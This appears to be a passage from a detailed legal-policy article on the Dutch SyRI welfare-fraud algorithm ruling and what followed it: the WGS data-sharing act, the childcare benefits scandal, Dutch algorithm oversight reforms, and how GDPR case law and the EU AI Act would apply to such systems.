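Appelman and colleagues think the judges should have decided the point. They argue that skipping the test lent some legitimacy to the government's secrecy by treating it as a defect that enough safeguards could repair. Rachovitsa and Johann say in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI in the Digital Welfare State* that digital welfare projects are likely to fall short of basic requirements of legality and protection against arbitrariness.

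SyRI would have been an interesting test of foreseeability. A law is foreseeable if people can adjust their conduct to it (6.66), and the state kept the risk model secret because people might do so (6.49). The state could have answered that the rules on benefits were public and only the method of detection was secret. In surveillance cases, the European Court has held that people need not be able to foresee when the authorities will watch them, provided the law clearly limits the power to do so. The SyRI legislation might have failed that requirement as well, given how little data it excluded.

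A court needs only one ground to set legislation aside, so the court did not err by leaving open whether the law was too vague. But this made the ruling easier to work around, because a finding of vagueness would have given parliament more direct guidance on what a new law had to include.

### Equality and social security

In *Regulating algorithmic decision-making one case at the time*, Meuwese (2020) calls the court's focus on Article 8 "remarkable" because the coalition mainly argued that SyRI led to stigma and unequal treatment. The judges acknowledged that argument but treated it mainly as another consequence of the lack of transparency.

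Appelman and colleagues are similarly concerned that the judges dealt with discrimination under Article 8 ECHR, as a matter of transparency and safeguards, rather than under Article 14, which prohibits it. They worry this could suggest that discrimination is a technical fault that disclosure can fix. They also note that the judges cited none of the European Court's case law on welfare rights. *The Dutch SyRI Case*, on the IACL-AIDC Blog, likewise proposes treating the dispute as one about the right to social security and the stigmatisation of people on benefits. Maranka Wieringa, a Utrecht researcher, and two co-authors made the point in the title of a 2020 article, which translates as "The discussion about SyRI should not focus only on privacy".

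Some of this criticism should be directed at the coalition. Its claims, as the judgment lists them, invoked the rights to privacy, data protection, a fair trial and an effective remedy, but neither Article 14 nor a right to social security. Dutch judges can add legal grounds of their own, but not missing facts. To establish discrimination, they would have needed to know whom SyRI flagged and why, or at least how its results differed between groups, and the state disclosed none of this.

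Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the link between privacy and non-discrimination innovative. It helps claimants, who can rely on an unexamined risk of bias without proving that bias occurred. But a fully transparent system could still concentrate on poor districts, and the judgment offers much less protection against that.

### Room for a redrafted SyRI

The judges explained why SyRI failed "in its current form" but did not set conditions for a lawful successor. Meuwese therefore concludes that the judgment "merely sets the stage for the next judicial battle". Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius expect that other fraud detection systems might survive if the state is more open about them. The University of Antwerp goes further, suggesting that the judges implicitly legitimised predictive models.

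In the judges' defence, they had to rule on the legislation before them, and designing a replacement is parliament's job. Dommering accepts that division, writing that politicians still set the direction but must observe the privacy rules more carefully.

The judgment indicates that a new law would need to address insight into the indicators and the model, notice to the people concerned, and independent review of each project's full data set. It is much less clear about how many of these would be enough. The judges weighed the defects together and left open the possibility that "further legal safeguards" could compensate for a secret risk model (6.95). A government could therefore keep the model secret, add an independent reviewer and argue that it had complied, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

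### Automated decisions after SCHUFA

The coalition argued that a risk report was the kind of fully automated decision that Article 22 GDPR bans, because an analyst who only removes false positives adds no meaningful human judgement. The state denied this and said that it met the exceptions to the ban in any case.

The court found that a risk report had no legal effect but did significantly affect the person it concerned, partly because of how long the ministry could keep it and who could use it (6.59). It did not decide whether the process was solely automated or whether an exception applied (6.60).

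The EU Court of Justice has since clarified what counts as an automated decision. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 7 December 2023) concerned a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender had turned down an applicant after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as making a decision and the lender usually could not explain the score.

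This weakens the argument that a SyRI risk report merely proposed an investigation, because a preparatory step can now count as the decision. Article 22 would still probably not apply if the inspectorate's analysts weighed each file properly, but it might if they approved nearly everything. The judgment contains no figure for how many hits they rejected. For Article 22 to apply, the agencies would also have to draw strongly on the reports, and in Capelle the reports led to no investigations.

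Even then, the state could invoke the exception for decisions that national law authorises. Appelman and colleagues note that the GDPR's preamble gives monitoring fraud and tax evasion as an example. But the exception requires suitable safeguards for people's rights, and the Hague court had found the safeguards in the SyRI legislation insufficient under Article 8.

A later Court of Justice ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), is relevant to SyRI's secrecy. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that people in this position have a right to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

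If SyRI's scores had counted as automated decisions, the coalition could have used this ruling to argue that the state had to show the risk model at least to the judges. The state would probably have replied that fraud detection is not a trade secret, and that the GDPR lets national law restrict access to data for important public interests. But such a restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so the state would still have had to justify keeping the model from the court.

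## What changed in Dutch and European law after the ruling?

### The decision not to appeal

On 23 April 2020 state secretary Van Ark told parliament that the government would not appeal. Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020) gives the reasons: no SyRI projects were running, no agency had asked for one in some time, the ministry would not consider any new request, and SyRI had not proved efficient or effective.

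Van Ark still wanted to link files, and stressed in the letter that the judges had accepted new technology as a legitimate way to fight fraud. The joint intervention teams were to continue. Van Ark wanted to develop a new instrument with the agencies that had used SyRI and with outside experts, and thought it was not yet fully settled what the right to privacy meant for such technology.

A month later the coalition wrote that the government's decision not to appeal showed that it agreed with the court. That reads too much into the letter, because a government can also decline to appeal when the system isn't worth defending, and Van Ark came close to admitting this.

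It is hard to establish whether the campaign changed the government's thinking. Voeten's 2022 thesis examined this, but its few interviews reveal little about what ministers and officials thought. The government's next bill is better evidence. It went to parliament less than a week after Van Ark's letter and provided for far more data sharing than SyRI had.

### The WGS, from framework law to named partnerships

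That bill was the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Data Processing by Partnerships Act, WGS), which the coalition called "Super SyRI". The justice ministry had been working on it since well before the ruling. The 2018 consultation version, Internetconsultatie.nl's *Conceptwetsvoorstel gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS)*, named no partnerships and would have applied to any that the government set up or designated by decree.

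The Platform responded on 14 September 2018, while the SyRI case was still pending. Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten's *Advies conceptwetsvoorstel Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden (concept WGS)* (2018) contains these main objections:

- **Open-ended purposes.** A partnership had to serve a "weighty" public interest, but the draft's list of purposes seemed to cover every field in which the government is active.
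- **Unspecified data.** The draft left the categories of data to later decrees and excluded none. The SyRI legislation at least had a closed list.
- **Secret profiling.** Partnerships could combine and profile data and keep a register of risk reports. People would learn that they were in it only by asking, and a participant with "weighty reasons" could block an explanation of how the analysis worked.
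- **No supervision.** The draft contained no independent oversight of its own.

The Platform used smart electricity meters as an example of why the amount of data matters. A meter that records consumption every 15 minutes produces 96 readings a day. One day's readings show little, but a month's give a revealing picture of a household and may even allow someone to infer its religion.

The Platform's best legal argument was that the Dutch constitution requires an act of parliament for intrusions on privacy. The drafters thought a decree would be enough, because EU law takes precedence and the GDPR does not require an act. The Platform replied that the GDPR only gives member states room to create a legal basis, and that a Dutch one must still satisfy the constitution. The data protection authority and the Council of State also objected to leaving such matters to decrees.

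After the Council of State had given its advice, the government added four existing partnerships to the bill:

- the Care and Safety Houses (ZVHs), which deal with domestic violence, youth crime and people with seriously confused behaviour;
- the Regional Information and Expertise Centres (RIECs), which fight organised crime;
- the Financial Expertise Centre (FEC), which works against illicit money flows;
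- the Criminal and Unaccountable Assets Infobox (iCOV), which reports on hidden assets that may come from crime or tax evasion.

The coalition wrote to the cabinet on 25 May 2020. In Platform Burgerrechten's *Behandeling wetsvoorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2020), it said the bill was even less limited than SyRI. It also complained that the late addition had bypassed public consultation and both official advisers, and asked for a separate bill for each partnership. The comparison with SyRI was fair for the part of the bill on future partnerships, which specified neither the participants nor the data. It was less convincing for the four existing partnerships, because naming them in the act was a step towards what the critics had asked for.

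The House of Representatives amended the bill and passed it on 17 December 2020. The Senate then took three and a half years.

At the Senate's request, the data protection authority gave its third opinion on the bill in November 2021. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) acknowledged improvements but advised the Senate to reject the bill as it stood. It was mainly concerned that the bill set no clear threshold for starting an investigation, so a partnership could in principle examine almost anyone. The authority had proposed a model based on the reporting of unusual financial transactions, in which analysis follows a report. The government had replied that under the WGS the analysis should produce the risk report. The authority's chair, Wolfsen, said that the bill went further than SyRI and made unlimited surveillance possible, according to the trade publication Computable.

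Nine days later, the Council of State called the bill an important improvement on existing practice (Raad van State, 2021). The two bodies were partly answering different questions, since the Council compared the bill with what the partnerships already did, while the authority compared it with what fundamental rights require.

The government then narrowed the power to create partnerships by decree. An amending act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking* (2024), allows it to use this power only when it cannot wait for a law, and requires it to submit a bill as soon as possible afterwards. If either chamber rejects the bill, the government must withdraw the decree at once. The SyRI-coalitie was not satisfied and predicted in *Behandeling voorstel Wet Gegevensverwerking door Samenwerkingsverbanden* (2024) that parliament would again be asked to approve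 something officials were already doing, as had happened with SyRI.

### The dispute about a judge

By November 2023 the data protection authority was much more positive about the bill and its draft decree. It thought both were far better considered, with satisfactory transparency and scope for scrutiny. But it now also demanded that a judge approve every planned use of data in a partnership beforehand. It argued that the participants have no incentive to block an exchange that one of them finds useful, and that the effect on people who are not yet suspects can be as serious as that of a house search or a telephone tap.

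The government refused in its written reply to the Senate, the *Nadere memorie van antwoord* (Eerste Kamer, 2024). It estimated that iCOV handled about 16,000 queries a year, the RIECs 1,300 cases and the FEC 80 data operations, and said that judges could not review them all. It also argued that the GDPR makes the participants responsible, with checks by the authority and the courts afterwards. It added that a partnership, unlike a telephone tap, collects nothing new, because participants may exchange only data they already lawfully hold.

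The argument about numbers is strong for iCOV but weak for the FEC, where a judge would have between one and two files a week. The argument that nothing new is collected is weaker still, because SyRI also used only existing files, and the judges in The Hague were concerned about what the state could learn by combining them.

In the debate on 11 June 2024, recorded in the Eerste Kamer's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, Senator Griffioen of the farmers' party BBB proposed a compromise. An independent administrative body would review only serious intrusions, with an exception for urgent cases. Griffioen relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling that required such a check for certain serious intrusions ordered by a public prosecutor.

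The Senate approved the WGS a week later, on 18 June. The BBB voted in favour, along with the governing VVD, the PVV, the CDA, D66 and several smaller parties (Eerste Kamer, *Stemming Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2024). All but one member of GroenLinks-PvdA voted against, as did the SP, Volt, the Party for the Animals and FVD. The law took effect on 1 March 2025, according to Government of the Netherlands (2024).

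### How far does "Super SyRI" fit?

The government argued that agencies working on the same problem often could not tell what information they were allowed to share. The justice minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, said that unclear rules caused deadlock just when agencies needed to act together, and that clear rules would also protect personal data better. This is plausible for cases such as domestic violence, where the police, a care provider and the municipality may each know only some of the facts.

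The safeguards listed by the Dutch government include criteria that a signal, request or case must meet before a partnership may process data, a committee that advises on legality and the risk of discrimination, independent privacy audits, data quality checks, and a contact point for people who want to exercise their GDPR rights. The minister also promised a test of the main safeguards after one year, in addition to the usual review after five.

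| | SyRI | WGS as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Aim** | Finding fraud with benefits and taxes, and breaches of labour law | Fighting organised crime and money laundering, tracing assets, handling complex care and safety cases |
| **Starting point** | In Rotterdam, all households in the chosen districts | A signal, request or case that meets set criteria |
| **Participants** | Public agencies | Public agencies, and private parties in all but iCOV |
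| **Scale** | Five projects | Thousands of queries and cases a year |
| **Notice to people** | Only if they asked | GDPR duty to inform, with exceptions |
| **Review beforehand** | Non-binding advice from the LSI | Advisory committee; no binding independent check |

The nickname suited the 2018 draft well, but it describes the enacted law's reach better than its method. The WGS covers more sensitive information and more kinds of participants than SyRI did. However, a partnership will usually start with a particular person or case, whereas SyRI was used to search for people within a chosen district.

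Two definitions in Staatsblad (2024), the official text of the act, bring the WGS closer to SyRI. The participants in a RIEC may designate groups, areas or business sectors for attention if there are signs of structural law-breaking that points to organised crime. The act also allows automated analysis without human intervention, in forms that a decree must specify. Using both powers on one neighbourhood would be quite similar to using SyRI, though for a different purpose.

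People may also not always be told when organisations exchange their data. Computable reports that they receive a message, but the government told the Senate that the GDPR's duty to inform has exceptions, for example when telling someone would interfere with an investigation. The coalition objected that a single participant could also block a person's request to see the data.

The coalition enclosed three press reports with its May 2024 letter. They described people who had got into trouble after agencies shared information about them, including a man wrongly labelled a drug suspect and a youth worker suspected of subsidy fraud. These cases predate the WGS. They show that sharing unchecked suspicions can do harm, but the government could also cite them as a reason to regulate such sharing.

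### The childcare benefits scandal

The coalition's letters also referred to the childcare benefits scandal (toeslagenaffaire), which people often confuse with SyRI but which involved a different agency and system. For more than a decade, the benefits department of the tax administration wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters or demanded large repayments over small mistakes. A parent who could not prove payment of a few hundred euros of their own contribution might have to repay the whole year's allowance. Tens of thousands of families suffered, and many fell into debt. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021.

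The department used a self-learning risk model to choose applications for manual checks, and one of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The data protection authority found this discriminatory. The model only selected files, though, and most of the financial harm came later, when officials stopped payments and reclaimed money under a very harsh reading of the law.

SyRI belonged to the ministry of social affairs, and there is no evidence that its two completed projects led to any recovery decisions. The comparison is reasonable with regard to secrecy, because in both cases people could not find out why the authorities had picked them. But it would be wrong to cite the families' losses as damage done by SyRI. Those losses show what can happen when a risk model feeds into harsh enforcement. In SyRI's case, the poor quality of the signals may have prevented this.

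### Algorithm reforms and their record in practice

Several reforms followed the ruling and the scandal. The scandal probably did more to cause them, because it had many identifiable victims and brought down a cabinet.

In December 2022 the government opened a public **algorithm register**, where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. Registration is government policy but not a general statutory duty. In 2021 the interior ministry published a **human-rights impact assessment** (IAMA) developed by Utrecht University. Officials use it to examine why they want an algorithm, what data and method it uses, how they will use its results, and which fundamental rights it affects. In 2022 the House of Representatives passed a motion asking the government to make such assessments compulsory, but the motion did not create a legal duty. The GDPR does require a data protection impact assessment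 where processing is likely to pose a high risk.

The third reform was **algorithm supervision**. Since January 2023, a department of the data protection authority has tracked the risks of algorithms and coordinated the work of different regulators. The authority gained no new power to ban or fine through this reform, and its binding powers still come mainly from the GDPR.

A recent case shows the weakness of a voluntary register. Since 2022 the benefits agency, Dienst Toeslagen, has used an algorithm called Persoonlijk begeleiden ("personal guidance") to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency offers these parents a personal adviser who helps them report changes in income or living situation on time. On 5 December 2026 Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), citing de Volkskrant, reported that the agency was still using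 the algorithm without having registered it, despite criticism from the Netherlands Court of Audit.

The algorithm is meant to prevent debt. By June 2024, more than 1,800 parents had accepted help, and the agency had found most of them through the algorithm. In May 2025, however, the Court of Audit found serious flaws. It was worried that information parents gave their advisers could be used for supervision or fraud detection, because colleagues who looked for abuse could read the advisers' notes. The coalition had raised the same problem of purpose limitation about SyRI. Parents may well decide not to ask for help if fraud investigators can read what they tell their advisers.

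According to Van Arendonk's article *Onderzoek* (2026), researchers examined 1,400 of the benefits agency's files and found no sign that it had discriminated against families of Turkish or Moroccan background, although these families did face additional checks more often. The researchers suggested this was because the families' files more often lacked the data needed to calculate the benefit, and because more of the families were self-employed, with incomes that vary.

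Both explanations are plausible, but the exact cause remains unknown. A neutral criterion can also be indirectly discriminatory if it disadvantages one group without sufficient justification. The researchers used surnames to identify people's backgrounds, so they had to leave out Surinamese and Antillean families, whose names were too similar to Dutch ones. Surinamese and Caribbean Dutch people were among those hit hardest by the earlier scandal, which this study did not examine. The responsible state secretary, Eerenberg, saw no sign of discrimination either, but called the differences undesirable.

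Amnesty International thinks better safeguards are not enough. In June 2026 it called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government, and for public bodies to stop using them in the meantime, as Van Trigt's article *Amnesty International* (2026) reports. The article also notes that there is little evidence such algorithms work, and SyRI's record supports this. But a complete ban would need to define risk profiling carefully, or it might also prohibit a system like Persoonlijk begeleiden, which selects people in order to help them.

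### Influence and resemblance in Europe

The ruling has had a documented influence in the Netherlands. For instance, in its 2021 advice on the WGS, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cited the judgment's point that people who do not trust the state to protect their privacy will be less willing to provide data.

The ruling's link to European law is much less clear. The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not mention SyRI. Some of its duties correspond closely to the defects that the Hague judges found, but this may be because the judges and the EU legislators both drew on data protection and human rights law. The same caution applies to the *SCHUFA* ruling, which arose from a German dispute.

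### Would the EU AI Act cover a system like SyRI?

The AI Act covers systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules defined solely by people. If SyRI was the "simple decision tree" that Van Ark described, and officials had chosen the indicators, points and cut-off themselves, the Act probably would not cover it. It probably would cover a decision tree that software had learned from past fraud cases, even if nobody changed the tree afterwards. The self-learning model in the childcare benefits scandal would be a much clearer case of AI than SyRI.

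A simple system can therefore fall entirely outside the Act, however many files it links. Article 8 ECHR and the GDPR would still apply. The remaining analysis is based on the assumption that a new version of SyRI would count as AI.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits social scoring systems that evaluate people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is disproportionate or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of a welfare agency that estimates fraud risk from irrelevant characteristics, such as a spouse's nationality. An agency may use relevant, lawfully collected data.

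The SyRI indicators that the government disclosed would probably pass this test. For example, someone who receives social assistance as a single person and healthcare allowance as part of a couple has given two agencies conflicting information, which is relevant to whether the benefit is correct. It is impossible to judge the indicators that stayed secret.

A new SyRI would probably be high-risk under the AI Act where it dealt with benefits, but it is less clear whether its checks on taxes and labour law would be. Annex III of the Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The state could argue, as it did in The Hague, that a risk report only proposes an investigation, but the Act's preamble also refers to checking whether recipients are legitimately entitled to a benefit, which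 is what SyRI was for. The Act exempts systems that perform only a preparatory task, but not if they profile people.

Before first using a high-risk system of this kind, an agency would have to assess its impact on fundamental rights. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the agency will do if things go wrong. The agency would also have to register its use in an EU database and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. These duties would meet part of the Hague court's criticism, but they would not require the agency to publish its indicators or cut-off, or to get an independent body's approval for each combination of files.

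In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. The dates that now matter for a system like SyRI are:

- **2 February 2025:** the ban on social scoring began to apply.
- **2 December 2027:** the high-risk duties begin to apply to the systems listed in Annex III. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2030:** public authorities must bring high-risk systems that they were already using before December 2027 into line with the Act. If they significantly change a system's design after that date in 2027, the duties apply sooner.

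A benefits agency that introduces such a system in 2026 could use it for more than three years before the Act requires a fundamental-rights assessment.
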